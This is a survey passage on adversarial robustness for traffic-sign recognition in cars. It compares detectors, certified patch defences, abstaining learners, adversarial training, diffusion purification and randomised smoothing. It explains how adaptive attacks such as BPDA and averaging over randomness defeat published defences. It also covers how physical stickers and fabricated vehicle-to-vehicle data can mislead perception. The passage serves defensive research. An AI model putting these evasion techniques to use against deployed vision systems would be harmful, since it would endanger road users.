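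That result is much better than most of the ten detectors achieved in 2017, but Chen and colleagues tested their defence against one kind of adaptive attack, which they designed themselves. They acknowledge that the function the attack minimises could be improved. An AUC of 0.95 also doesn't show how many attacks the detector would catch at a false positive rate low enough for a car.

All of these adaptive attacks were digital, meaning the attacker set the exact value of every pixel the model received. Someone who puts stickers on a sign has much less control, because the camera adds noise and blur and the view keeps changing. If the car checks for consistency, the stickers must also fool each model in the same way, look consistent to every camera that sees them, and keep doing both from one frame to the next. A single printed pattern has to meet all these conditions, which is a reason to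 expect consistency checks to hold up better on the road than detectors did in digital tests.

There is little direct evidence for this so far. Chen and colleagues also tried a physical patch that hid traffic signs from the object detection model, and their system caught it in real time. But the patch was designed only to hide signs, which is easier than hiding them while keeping two models in agreement.

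Physical attacks also make some detectors less useful. Feature squeezing removes fine detail, but a sticker 32 pixels wide in the image would survive a 2×2-pixel median filter almost unchanged. The classifier would then probably label both the original and the smoothed copy "Speed Limit 45", so the detector's score would stay low.

Consistency checks lose much of their advantage when the attacker can supply data directly. Some experimental systems let cars share what their sensors detect, so that each can see around obstacles. Zhang, Zhang and Mao (2026), in *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving*, studied an attacker who controls one of the cars and sends false data to the others. Existing defences compare the cars' reports for large contradictions, such as a vehicle that only one car can see. This attacker moves a real vehicle's apparent position by up to half a metre per frame,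 so that it seems to drift into the victim's lane.

The existing defences caught fewer than 13% of these attacks. One defence raises an alarm only when the contradictory area exceeds about 2.7 square metres, and a car shifted by one metre still overlaps its true position too much to create an area that large. Another defence averages differences over about 140,000 locations, of which the attack changes only about 50. In simulated driving, the attack caused unnecessary braking in 75% of the scenarios designed for it.

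Zhang and colleagues also built a detector that checks only the areas around vehicles that matter to the car's next move. It caught between 58% and 84% of the attacks at a false positive rate of 5%. These systems exchange 10 to 20 frames a second, so that rate means roughly one false alarm every one to two seconds.

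## Is it easier to detect an attack than to answer correctly under it?

Detection is easier, but by less than many researchers assumed. Tramèr proved in 2022 that a detector that works against changes up to a given distance can be turned into a classifier that answers correctly against changes up to half that distance. The classifier needs a search that no real system could finish, so a fast detector may still exist where an equally strong fast classifier doesn't. Against patches, proofs of detection cover more images than proofs of correct classification, though some of that lead comes from accepting false alarms. If the attacker can submit any input at all, only a model that may abstain can offer a guarantee.

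### From a detector to a classifier at half the distance

Take a detector that labels a clean input x correctly and, for every altered input within distance ε of x, outputs either the right label or ⊥. Tramèr uses it to build a classifier that never outputs ⊥. Given an input x̂, which may or may not be attacked, the classifier works as follows:

1. Run the detector on x̂. If it outputs a label, use that label.
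2. If it outputs ⊥, search for an input x′ within ε/2 of x̂ that the detector accepts, and use the label of x′.
3. If there is no such input, pick a label at random.

Suppose the attacker has moved x by at most ε/2 to reach x̂. If the detector accepts x̂, its label is right, because x̂ is within ε of x. If it rejects x̂, the search cannot come back empty, because x itself is within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector accepts x. The search may find some other input x′ first, but the triangle inequality (a direct route is never longer than a detour) gives

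d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε

so x′ is also within the range where the detector never outputs a wrong label. Whatever the search finds therefore has the right label. Averaged over all inputs, the classifier's robust risk at ε/2 is no higher than the detector's robust risk with detection at ε. Its error rate on clean inputs is no higher either.

In a one-dimensional example, clean inputs of class A sit at 0 and clean inputs of class B at 10. The detector labels inputs within 1 of 0 as A and inputs within 1 of 10 as B, and outputs ⊥ for all others. It is robust at ε = 8, since an attacker who starts at 0 must reach 9 to get a wrong label. The classifier built from it searches up to 4 in each direction from its input.

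If the attacker moves an A-input to 4, the detector rejects it. The search covers everything from 0 to 8, finds A as the only class label, and answers A. If the attacker moves the input to 5, the search covers 1 to 9 and finds both classes, so the guarantee no longer holds. No classifier could do better at 5, because a B-input moved by 5 arrives at the same point and a single answer can't be right for both. The factor of two arises because the detector can safely output ⊥ for either input.

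Error-correcting codes have the same factor of two. Suppose a sender transmits every bit three times, as 000 or 111. If noise flips one or two of the three copies, the receiver gets a mixed string, which reveals the error. But the receiver can correct only one flip, by choosing the nearer valid string, such as 000 for 001.

The theorem also has a converse: a classifier robust at ε/2 can be turned into a detector robust at ε. The detector rejects an input if the classifier gives a different label to any point within ε/2 of it, and otherwise outputs the classifier's label. Suppose this detector accepted an attacked input x̂, at most ε from x, with a wrong label. The classifier would then give that wrong label everywhere within ε/2 of x̂, including at the midpoint between x and x̂. But the midpoint is also within ε/2 of x, where a robust classifier must give the correct label, so this cannot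 happen. In the example, a classifier that answers A below 5 and B from 5 upwards becomes a detector that rejects roughly everything between 1 and 9, as the original detector does.

In the converse, the new detector rejects every clean input that has a differently labelled neighbour within ε/2, so its clean accuracy drops to the classifier's robust accuracy.

### Checking 14 published detectors

Researchers can use the theorem to judge claims about detectors. Suppose a paper reports 90% robust accuracy with detection on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. Few long-standing detectors exist for comparison, but the claim implies a classifier with 90% robust accuracy at ε = 4/255. The best classifier Tramèr knew of at that ε, trained without extra data, reached about 79%.

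Tramèr applied this test to 14 published detectors. Where a paper gave separate error rates, Tramèr added the false positive rate, the share of missed attacks and the ordinary error rate, and subtracted the total from 100%. The total can count the same image twice, so the result tends to understate what the papers claimed. For 12 of the 14, the implied classifier was still better than the best existing one. The table shows six of the detectors.

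| Images | Detector's budget ε | Claimed robust accuracy with detection | Best classifier at ε/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2.9 (2-norm) | 75% | 30% |
| CIFAR-10 | 20/255 (∞-norm) | 81% | 59% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 (∞-norm) | 66% | 79% |
| ImageNet | 10/255 (∞-norm) | 76% | 30% |
| ImageNet, feature squeezing | 1.0 (2-norm) | 67% | 54% |
| ImageNet | 26/255 (∞-norm) | 7% | 5% |

The margin was usually large, but not in the last row. The strangest claim was that a detector of attacks on handwritten digits had 74% robust accuracy against changes of up to 8.9 in the 2-norm. That limit is much larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest image of a different digit, so an attacker could usually replace a 3, for example, with a real image of an 8.

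Most of the 14 papers had tested only fixed attacks, and stronger attacks later broke several of the detectors. The theorem alone doesn't prove any of the claims false. A designer could reply that a classifier with unlimited time to search ought to beat practical ones, so a detector that implies such a classifier isn't suspicious. Tramèr concedes that nobody knows whether extra computation helps in this way, but thinks it probably doesn't. Classifiers trained on attacked images can already reach 100% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training set but do much worse on new images. This suggests that they lack data rather than computing power, and the construction adds no data.

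Certified defences fit the factor of two closely, and weak attacks cannot inflate their figures. One certified classifier for CIFAR-10 had 39% robust accuracy at a perturbation budget of 4/255, and a certified detector from other researchers had 37% at 8/255. When the budgets were doubled to 8/255 and 16/255, the figures were 33% and 32%. Tramèr gives this comparison less weight because unlimited computation would clearly help with certification, since one could check every point within the budget.

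### What the theorem leaves open

The search in the second step is the problem for any system with a deadline. With a search radius of 4/255, each of the 150,528 colour values in a 224 by 224 image can take up to nine values, so the number of candidate images has more than 143,000 digits. A car could try a shortcut, such as following gradients towards an image that the detector accepts. If the detector is robust, any accepted image within range would have the right label. But a shortcut is not guaranteed to find one before the car reaches the junction, or at all.

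The equivalence therefore concerns what is possible with unlimited computation, but a car has only a few hundredths of a second to compute its answer. For some artificial tasks, researchers have proved that learning a robust classifier is computationally hard, under standard assumptions from cryptography. Those results don't carry over to detectors, because a fast detector would imply only a slow robust classifier.

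The converse is easier to put into practice. A certified classifier can often prove quickly that its answer stays the same throughout the region around an input, and the system can output ⊥ whenever the proof fails. This replaces the search but causes some extra rejections, since the proof can fail on a safe input.

The theorem also doesn't apply to patches, because patch size violates the triangle inequality. Suppose the size of a change is the width of the smallest square that covers it. An attacker puts a 32-pixel patch in one corner of a 224-pixel image, and a search then changes a 32-pixel square in the opposite corner. Each change has size 32, so the triangle inequality would limit the combined change to 64, but the smallest square that covers both is the whole image, which has size 224. For patches, we can only compare actual defences.

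### Certified detection and certified recovery of patched images

The leading certified defences against patches, such as PatchCleanser, use masks placed so that at least one covers the whole patch, wherever the attacker puts it.

For detection, suppose the model gives the right label to every masked copy of a clean stop sign. No matter how an attacker patches the sign, one mask hides the entire patch. That masked copy is identical to a masked copy of the clean sign, so the model labels it "stop". If the model labels the full image "Speed Limit 45", the two labels differ and the detector raises an alarm.

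To recover the label, a defence must also work out which copy's label is correct. PatchCleanser takes each copy whose label differs from the majority and adds a second mask, trying every mask in turn. If the first mask already hides the patch, the second only hides a little more of a clean sign, and the model should keep predicting "stop". If the patch is still visible and the label is wrong, one of the second masks will cover the patch and the label will change. If no second mask changes a copy's label, PatchCleanser returns that label.

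If no copy survives, PatchCleanser returns the majority label. This is safe because, if the majority were wrong, the copy whose mask covers the patch would have been in the minority, and PatchCleanser would already have returned that copy's label. Xiang and colleagues proved that the output is always right if the model labels the clean image correctly under every pair of masks.

Detection requires a model that classifies an image correctly with one mask applied, while recovery requires it to do so with two, a rough counterpart to the factor of two in Tramèr's theorem. With 36 masks, proving detection means checking 36 masked copies of an image, and proving recovery means checking 666.

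*CrossCert* compares several defences on ImageNet against a patch covering 2% of the image. ViP and *PatchCensor* (2021) are certified detectors. CrossCert runs PatchCleanser alongside a second recovery method and raises an alarm if the two disagree or if PatchCleanser falls back on the majority prediction.

| Defence | What the proof guarantees for every possible patch | Share of test images |
|---|---|---|
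| ViP | Right label or an alarm | 74.0% |
| PatchCensor | Right label or an alarm | 66.2% |
| CrossCert | Right label or an alarm | 63.2% |
| PatchCleanser | Right label | 57.8% |
| CrossCert | Right label and no alarm | 39.5% |

Part of ViP's lead probably comes from better training of its underlying model. PatchCensor and PatchCleanser, which used the same type of model, are about 8 percentage points apart. The original PatchCleanser paper reports 62.1% at this patch size, which would halve that gap.

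False alarms account for more of the difference. ViP raises an alarm whenever its predictions on the masked copies differ from its answer, even if nobody has attacked the image. It labelled 82.8% of clean images correctly but would have raised an alarm on about one in nine of those. ViP therefore gives a correct answer without an alarm on 74.0% of clean images, while PatchCleanser answers correctly on 81.8%. Xiang and colleagues found something similar when they ran an older masking detector, Minority Reports, with PatchCleanser's masks. Minority Reports certified 74.3% of images at its most sensitive setting, but both defences certified about 60% when their clean accuracy was about the same, near 84%.

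Newer detectors have higher figures, which should be read with the same care. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reports a gap of 0.1 percentage points between clean accuracy and certified detection at this patch size, compared with 9.1 for ViP. Its detector, HiCert, can certify an image even if some masked copies get a wrong label, provided the model has low confidence in those labels. But HiCert also raises an alarm on such images when they are clean, and Zhou and colleagues accept this loss of usable answers for the sake of safety. Under Tramèr's robust risk with detection, these extra certificates would not improve HiCert's result, because a rejected clean image counts as an error.

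Road signs are harder to defend than most photographs, because a small symbol in the middle often determines the class. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (Saxena, Verma and colleagues, 2026) tested PatchCleanser on German signs with a patch covering 2.4% of the image. With an ordinarily trained model, PatchCleanser certified 4.8% of the signs. Its masks must be larger than the patch so that at least one covers the patch wherever it is, and each mask therefore hid about 9% of the image. A mask over the centre could hide the digits that distinguish speed-limit signs for 30, 50 and 80.

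With a smaller model, a single mask over the centre raised the error rate to between 50% and 59%, compared with about 3% for a mask at the border. PatchCleanser certified none of the speed limit signs with that model. A masking detector would have done poorly too, because it would have raised a false alarm on about half of the clean signs.

Saxena and colleagues then trained the models on signs with pairs of masks placed over them, most often near the centre. This raised the certified share for the larger model from 4.8% to 60.0%, while accuracy on clean signs with the defence running fell from 96.1% to 93.7%. All the patches were digital.

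Training can't help if the patch covers everything that identifies the sign, such as both digits of a speed limit. *PatchCensor* uses such cases as an argument for detection.

Later work on recovery has mostly built on PatchCleanser. *PatchCURE* (2023) lets designers trade certified robustness against accuracy and computing time, and *CertMask* (2025) still uses PatchCleanser as its state-of-the-art baseline. The percentages above all come from clean test images with known labels, so they estimate how often a defence will hold but don't guarantee a correct answer for the particular sign in front of a car. *MRCert* (2026) addresses this by certifying images after deployment, including images that already carry a patch.

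### When the attacker can submit anything

*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) sets no limit on how far an attacked input may be from a clean one. Some guarantee is still possible if the model may abstain, but none is possible if it must always answer, because an attacker who finds one input it gets wrong can submit that input repeatedly.

The Rejectron algorithm starts with a classifier h, trained on n labelled examples. An attacker who knows h can then replace any number of the next n inputs. Rejectron receives this whole batch, without labels, before it decides which inputs to reject. It searches for another classifier that agrees with h on all the training examples but disagrees with it on many inputs in the batch. It rejects the inputs on which the two disagree, and repeats this until no such classifier is left.

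This works because the true labelling rule is one of the classifiers Rejectron can choose. If h still got many of the remaining inputs wrong, the true rule would disagree with h on them, and the algorithm would not have stopped. Rejectron also never rejects a training example, so it rarely rejects new inputs of the same kind.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the share of the batch that gets a wrong answer is at most

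√( (2d/n) · log₂ 2n ) + (1/n) · log₂(1/δ)

and the same bound holds for the share of normal inputs that Rejectron rejects. Here d is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible a set of classifiers is: the size of the largest set of points that they can label in every possible way. With d = 10, n = 100,000 and δ = 0.01, the bound is about 6%. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, apart from logarithmic factors, no method can improve on √(d/n) in general, whereas ordinary learning without an attacker achieves d/n. For a modern vision network, d runs into the millions, so the bound would say nothing useful at any realistic n.

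The guarantee also depends on the true rule being among the available classifiers. If the best available classifier is wrong on a share η of inputs, no method can reduce errors and rejections below the order of √η, which is 10% for η = 1%. The system needs the whole batch before it decides, so it is unsuitable for a car that must act on each frame. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest uses where decisions can wait, such as a daily check of uploaded images for offensive content.

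*Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (Goel, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) removes the need for a batch. Inputs arrive one at a time over T rounds. In each round, the attacker either inserts an input of their choice or lets a normal one through. The system answers 0, 1 or ⊥, then learns the correct label. Every wrong answer counts as an error, and so does every ⊥ on a normal input, but a ⊥ on an inserted input does not.

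In the simplest example, inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and the correct label is 1 from some unknown threshold upwards. A system that must always answer can be wrong on a fixed share of all rounds, because the attacker can keep choosing points from the gap where the threshold might still be. If the system instead abstains inside the gap, by outputting ⊥, it is never wrong. Over T rounds, it abstains on at most 2 log T normal inputs on average, or about 28 in a million rounds, because normal inputs quickly narrow the gap.

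Their general algorithm abstains less readily. It keeps track of the rules that fit all the labels so far and, for each new input, calculates how much flexibility would remain if the label were 0 and if it were 1. It abstains when a lot would remain in both cases, which rarely happens with normal inputs. Otherwise it answers with the label that would leave more flexibility. If that answer is wrong, the remaining flexibility falls to at most 60% of its previous level, so the system can't make many such mistakes.

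Over T rounds, the average number of wrong answers is at most d² log T and the average number of needless abstentions is at most 6d, however many inputs the attacker inserts. With d = 10 and a million rounds, these limits are roughly 1,400 wrong answers and 60 needless abstentions.

These results require the algorithm to know the distribution of normal inputs and to learn the correct label after each answer. A car doesn't know that distribution, and it usually gets no correction after misreading a sign. The scoring also assumes that refusing to answer an attacked input does no harm, which is disputed in the stop sign case. Goel and colleagues have in mind a doctor who declines to guess at a diagnosis, or a car that hands control to its driver.

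*Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (Yu and Blanchard, 2026) drops the assumption that the distribution is known, at least for attackers who fix their inputs in advance, but its bounds are much weaker. For any α between 0 and 1/3, its algorithm makes on the order of T^(3α) wrong answers and d² · T^(1−α) needless abstentions over T rounds, ignoring logarithmic factors. With α = 1/4 and a million rounds, T^(3/4) is about 32,000, and the abstention bound multiplies this by d².

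Some of this loss is unavoidable. Yu and Blanchard prove that, even for some very simple sets of rules, every method faces some attacker who can force either at least T^α/32 wrong answers or at least T^(1−α)/2 needless abstentions. Their guarantees against attackers who adapt as they go cover only sets of rules with extra structure, such as linear classifiers. It is still unknown whether a method with such guarantees exists for every set of rules with a finite VC dimension.

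## Which defences keep the model answering, and what do they cost?

Adversarial training is the most thoroughly tested way to keep a model answering correctly, and it doesn't slow the model's answers. But the top-ranked models still get about a quarter of attacked CIFAR-10 images and 40% of attacked ImageNet images wrong, and the training usually lowers accuracy on unattacked images by several percentage points. Other defences clean the image first, combine the model's answers on many altered copies, or use several models. Most of these slow the system down, some by a factor of hundreds, and many lost much of their claimed robustness when other researchers attacked them. All of these defences normally return a label for every image, without warning the planner when the label is wrong.

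### Training on attacked images

The designer wants a model with a low robust risk. But robust risk counts each image as simply right or wrong, so a tiny change to the model usually leaves the count the same and gives no hint of how to improve it. Adversarial training therefore replaces the count with a loss L, a number that rises smoothly as the model's output moves away from the correct label. It looks for the model settings θ that solve

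min over θ of E [ max over δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L( f_θ(x + δ), y ) ]

where δ is the attacker's change to the image. The attacker picks δ to make the loss as large as possible, and the designer picks θ to make that worst case as small as possible. Training works on the two problems in turn:

1. Attack a batch of training images, usually by projected gradient descent (PGD). Each PGD step moves every pixel value slightly in the direction that raises the loss, then pulls back any value that has moved by more than ε.
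2. Adjust θ to lower the loss on the attacked images, using their correct labels.
3. Repeat with the next batch and the adjusted model.

Several of the training methods in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) use ten PGD steps per training update. Each step needs about as much computation as an ordinary update, so training takes roughly eleven times the usual computation. The finished model has the same size and structure as an ordinary one, and a car still runs it once per frame.

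In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues rank defended models by their accuracy under AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, and lower a model's score if someone finds a stronger attack. The top CIFAR-10 model correctly labels 93.7% of clean images and 73.7% of images attacked with a budget of 8/255. The top ImageNet model correctly labels 78.6% of clean images and 59.7% of images attacked with a smaller budget of 4/255. Ordinary models score 0% on attacked images from either dataset.

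More training data has raised these scores a lot. WideResNet-70-16, a large network, reached 57.1% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with the standard training images, 65.9% with extra images, and 70.7% with generated images. This fits Tramèr's view that robust classifiers lack data rather than computing power. Longer training can lower robust accuracy. In one run in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, robust accuracy on test images jumped when training switched to smaller adjustments after 100 passes through the data, then fell as training continued.

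RobustBench accepts only models that have usable gradients, involve no randomness and do no optimisation while running. Defences that break these rules often just make the attacker's search harder. One example is defensive distillation, an early method that trains a model on the softened outputs of another. Chattopadhyay and colleagues recount that it cut one attack's success rate from 95% to under 0.5% and shrank the gradients behind such attacks by a factor of 10³⁰. Carlini and Wagner then changed how the attack computed its gradients and fooled the distilled models every time.

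### What the training costs on clean images

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the models in RobustBench with ordinary models of the same or a similar architecture. On clean images, the robust models were on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 points less accurate on ImageNet. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of ten, the gap was 17.5 points. The CIFAR figures are approximate because many of the robust models use architectures that have no published score for an ordinary model.

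The gap looks larger when one counts errors. One of the most robust CIFAR-10 models misclassifies 6.4% of clean images, about thirteen times as many as the best ordinary model of any design, which misclassifies 0.5%.

One explanation for the lost accuracy is that ordinary models rely on faint cues. Suppose a group of pixels is on average 0.02 brighter in speed limit signs than in stop signs, on a scale from 0 to 1. A model that adds up hundreds of such cues can be very accurate on clean signs. But an attacker who can change each pixel by up to 8/255, or about 0.03, can reverse all of these cues at once. Adversarial training teaches the model to ignore them, so it loses the accuracy they provided. Tsipras and colleagues argued in 2019 that some loss of this kind is unavoidable.

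The loss has shrunk over time. By Bunzel's figures, the average robust ImageNet model trailed the best ordinary model of its time by 25 points in 2019 and by 14 points in 2024, the year of the newest models in the ranking. Bunzel gives four of the 2024 models higher robust accuracies than RobustBench does (75.3% instead of 73.1% for one of them), probably because Bunzel uses the AutoAttack score and RobustBench uses the lowest score from any attack.

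Adversarial training protects best against the kind of change used in training. In results listed in *CLIPure* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2025), a CIFAR-10 model trained on ∞-norm changes had 70.9% robust accuracy against such changes, while one trained on 2-norm changes had 53.3%. Against 2-norm changes, the first model had 69.7% and the second 84.8%.

Adversarial training can also reduce accuracy in fog. In a RobustBench test on images with heavy simulated fog, an ordinary model got 74.4% right, while three adversarially trained models got between 22.0% and 38.8%. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training does improve average accuracy across many kinds of noise, blur and weather. But cars encounter fog far more often than adversarial stickers, so their designers should test for fog separately.

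### Cleaning the image first

The form of purification that needs the least computation is an ordinary image operation, such as JPEG compression, which removes fine detail and some of the attacker's change. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested compression on AI agents that read the pages of a web shop. Accuracy was 40.0% against an attacker who did not know about the compression and 8.3% against one who did. Adding random noise to the image did little better, with 39.6% and 12.1%. These figures are rough because they come from 60 test cases, but the drop in accuracy when the attacker knows about the defence is much larger than the uncertainty.

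JPEG compression rounds numbers, which leaves the attacker no gradient to follow. Attackers usually get around this with BPDA, which means compressing the image as the defender would but computing the gradient as if compression had changed nothing. According to *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026), this works because compression and blurring leave an image nearly the same.

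Diffusion models offer a stronger kind of cleaning. These are image generators that learn to turn noise into a realistic image by removing a little noise at a time. DiffPure, which Nie and colleagues introduced in 2022, uses one in three steps:

1. Mix the input x̂ with random noise z to get √a · x̂ + √(1−a) · z, where a is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the image remains.
2. Remove the noise gradually with the diffusion model, which can take up to several hundred steps.
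3. Give the result to the classifier.

With a = 0.9, for example, the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.32, roughly ten times the largest change allowed by an attack budget of 8/255. The noise masks that change, and the diffusion model then fills in the kind of detail it learned from clean images.

Adding too little noise leaves some of the attack in place, while adding too much can erase the digit that distinguishes a 30 sign from an 80 sign. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Purification by Consistency-aware Latent Space Optimization on Data Manifolds*, point out that no single noise level suits attacks of different strengths, and that an attacker's changes don't look like random noise, so a model trained to remove random noise may leave part of them behind. A sticker is even harder to remove, because noise strong enough to hide it would probably hide the sign as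 well. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* reports that purification rarely restores the original image and mostly smooths the attacker's change into something less harmful.

### How robust is diffusion purification?

The answer depends heavily on the attack. Dai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models*, list three results for DiffPure with the same CIFAR-10 classifier and a budget of 8/255:

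| Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| BPDA, which computes gradients as if cleaning changed nothing | 81.6% |
| AutoAttack | 71.0% |
| PGD with gradients through a shortened denoising process, averaged over several random runs | 46.8% |

BPDA fails here because a diffusion model changes even a clean image considerably, which makes BPDA's approximate gradients misleading. The AutoAttack result is close to DiffPure's original claim of 70.64%, which *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) cites. But the original test estimated its gradients indirectly to save memory, and *NADD* (2026) notes that this method can overstate robust accuracy. The averaging in the third attack handles DiffPure's randomness by finding changes that work for most draws of the noise, not just one.

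Even 46.8% may be an overestimate. *Keep It Real* (2025) reports that an attack with the same budget cut a diffusion purifier's accuracy to 28.1% on average, or about 20% after counting the classifier's ordinary errors. The test could process only 16 images a day on each A100, a data-centre graphics processor, so two of them covered about 64 images in two days. That speed makes large tests impractical, but it may not deter an attacker who needs only one working sticker.

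The slowness also affects the defender, and several groups have tried to reduce it. When *Random Sampling for Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification* (2024) sped up DiffPure's denoising tenfold, both clean and robust accuracy fell.

A consistency model is a kind of diffusion model that can generate an image in a single step. Zhang, Yang and colleagues use one to search for clean images that resemble the input. Their method generates several images, compares each with the input, adjusts the numbers that produced it and generates it again. It repeats this generation step many times, then takes a vote among the labels of the resulting images.

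Dai and colleagues blur the image first and then restore its detail with 15 denoising steps. They report 80.9% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 against the attack that reduced DiffPure to 46.8%. But their blurring step blocks gradients, and they let the attacker use only the gradients of the diffusion part. An attacker who found a substitute for the missing gradients might do much better, as attackers have against JPEG compression. On images that an attacker generates from scratch, where no budget applies, robust accuracy was 34% to 38% for their method and 22% for DiffPure.

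### Defences that adapt to each image

Some defences run a small optimisation on every image they receive. They clean the image step by step, or adjust values inside the model, until some measure of normality improves. Although the defence runs after the attacker has committed to an image, an attacker who knows the procedure can run it beforehand and choose an image that still fools the model afterwards.

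In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) re-tested nine such defences on CIFAR-10 and found that all were less robust than their designers had claimed. The table shows five of them, all at a perturbation budget of 8/255.

| What the defence does for each image | Running time compared with the model alone | Claimed robust accuracy | Re-tested | Model without the defence |
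|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removes noise with a generative model | 176 times | 69.7% | 33.7% | 0.0% |
| Cleans the image with the help of a second network | 518 times | 51.0% | 3.7% | 0.0% |
| Adjusts the image by a hand-made rule | 8 times | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% |
| Adjusts the image with the help of other images | 407 times | 63.8% | 58.4% | 59.4% |
| Passes the features through a differential equation | 2 times | 57.8% | 52.2% | 53.9% |

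Four of the nine defences made an already robust model slightly weaker. Using an attack that needs only the model's final label and no gradients, Croce and colleagues found that the hand-made rule made no difference.

The differential equation defence appeared to help because its test was flawed. Its designers attacked the underlying model with AutoAttack, then checked whether the resulting images also fooled the defended model. But AutoAttack returns the original image when it fails, and the underlying model was already robust, so most of the "attacked" images were clean. AutoAttack also stops as soon as the label changes, so its successful attacks barely cross the decision boundary. When Croce and colleagues used images that maximised the loss instead, the defended model was slightly less accurate than the underlying one.

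CLIPure is a newer and much faster defence of this type. It builds on CLIP, a model that converts images and captions into comparable lists of numbers and picks the class whose caption best matches the image. CLIPure moves the image's numbers a little towards those of a caption that names no class ("a photo of a."), repeats this several times, and then classifies the image. Because it works on a short list of numbers instead of a whole image, it adds about 0.05 milliseconds to CLIP's running time of 0.36 milliseconds.

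In its designers' tests, CLIPure had 91.1% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 72.6% on ImageNet, far above the best scores in RobustBench, and it was slightly more accurate than plain CLIP on clean images. The tests used AutoAttack's strongest gradient attacks and BPDA with averaging. The results still need the same kind of re-test that Croce and colleagues carried out, because an optimisation inside the model can again hide useful gradients. RobustBench's rules would exclude CLIPure for that reason.

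### Voting over noisy copies

Randomised smoothing also adds random noise, but it comes with a proof. The system makes many copies of the image, adds different noise to each, runs the model on all of them and returns the most common label. The noise is Gaussian, with standard deviation σ for each pixel value. Let p_A be the probability that the model gives a noisy copy the winning label A, and p_B the probability of the second most common label. Then no change smaller than

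R = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) )

in the 2-norm can change the winner. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. It gives 0 for a probability of 0.5, 1.28 for 0.9 and −1.28 for 0.1. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius R is 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64.

The formula is derived from the worst possible model. When an attacker moves the image by a distance r, every noisy copy also moves by r. The votes for A drop fastest if a flat boundary lies directly across the attacker's path, with A on one side and every other label on the other. In that case Φ⁻¹(p_A) falls by r/σ, and A keeps its majority until it reaches zero. With any other model, A loses votes no faster, so the guarantee holds however much the attacker knows.

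Larger values of σ can give larger radii, but they also make the copies harder to recognise. When Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter tested the method on ImageNet in 2019, clean accuracy was 67% with σ = 0.25, 57% with σ = 0.5 and 44% with σ = 1. An ordinary model of the same type gets about 76%. With σ = 0.25, they could prove for 49% of the images that the answer was correct and would stay correct under any change up to 0.5.

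These radii are very small for large images. A 224 by 224 image has 150,528 colour values, and a change with a 2-norm of 0.64 spread evenly over them moves each one by less than half a level on the scale from 0 to 255. A sticker that turns a square of 32 by 32 pixels from black to white makes a change with a 2-norm of about 55. Randomised smoothing with Gaussian noise therefore gives no useful guarantee for the stop sign with stickers.

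The system has to estimate p_A from the votes, which takes most of the computation. Suppose n copies all receive the label A. If p_A were below 0.001^(1/n), the chance of a unanimous vote would be less than one in 1,000, so the system can use 0.001^(1/n) as a lower bound on p_A with 99.9% confidence. The table shows the largest radius the system can then prove when σ = 0.5.

| Noisy copies, all labelled A | Lower bound for p_A | Radius R |
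|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 1.91 |

Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 copies of each image for their proofs. A system that needs only the majority label can use far fewer, but then it cannot guarantee that the label would stay the same under changes up to a given size. The method can also abstain, returning ⊥, when the vote is too close, which makes it partly a detector.

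### Masking and smoothing patches

Hiding or weakening part of the image makes more sense against a patch than adding noise everywhere. PatchCleanser runs the model on every masked copy of the image, so 36 masks take 36 runs if all the labels agree. If they don't, a second round of masking can bring the total to 666. An attacked image can therefore take much longer to process than a clean one, which lets an attacker cause delays.

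PatchCleanser's certificates do not cover a patch larger than the designer planned for, or two separate patches if the masks allow for only one. PatchCleanser still returns a label for images without a certificate.

Local gradient smoothing needs no extra model runs. Adversarial patches often contain unusually sharp changes from one pixel to the next, so the defence smooths the regions where these changes exceed a threshold and passes the whole image to the model. Road signs also have sharp edges, such as the outlines of their digits, so lowering the threshold smooths more of the patch but also blurs more of the sign. There is no proof that the model will answer correctly under attack, and an attacker can look for patterns that survive the smoothing.

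### Using several models

An attacker may find it harder to fool several models than one. A random ensemble trains several different models and picks one at random for each image, so the attacker cannot know which one will answer.

The attacker can still look for a pattern that fools most of the models in the ensemble. If it fools three out of five, picking a model at random gives a wrong label 60% of the time. A car that processed 20 frames a second and picked a model at random for each one would misread a stop sign in about 12 of them, and its answer would keep switching between "stop" and "Speed Limit 45". Another part of the car could detect the switching, but the ensemble only outputs a label for each frame. If the five models voted instead, the answer would be steady but wrong. Against a pattern that fools only two of the five, voting gives the right answer every time, while a random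 pick is still wrong 40% of the time.

An ensemble helps less when its models fail on the same inputs, which is more likely if they learned from the same data. Picking a model at random adds less protection than it seems to, because an attacker can average over the possible picks. Croce and colleagues re-tested nine defences, three of which used randomness. Their attacks on those three included averaging, and all three did worse than their designers had reported.

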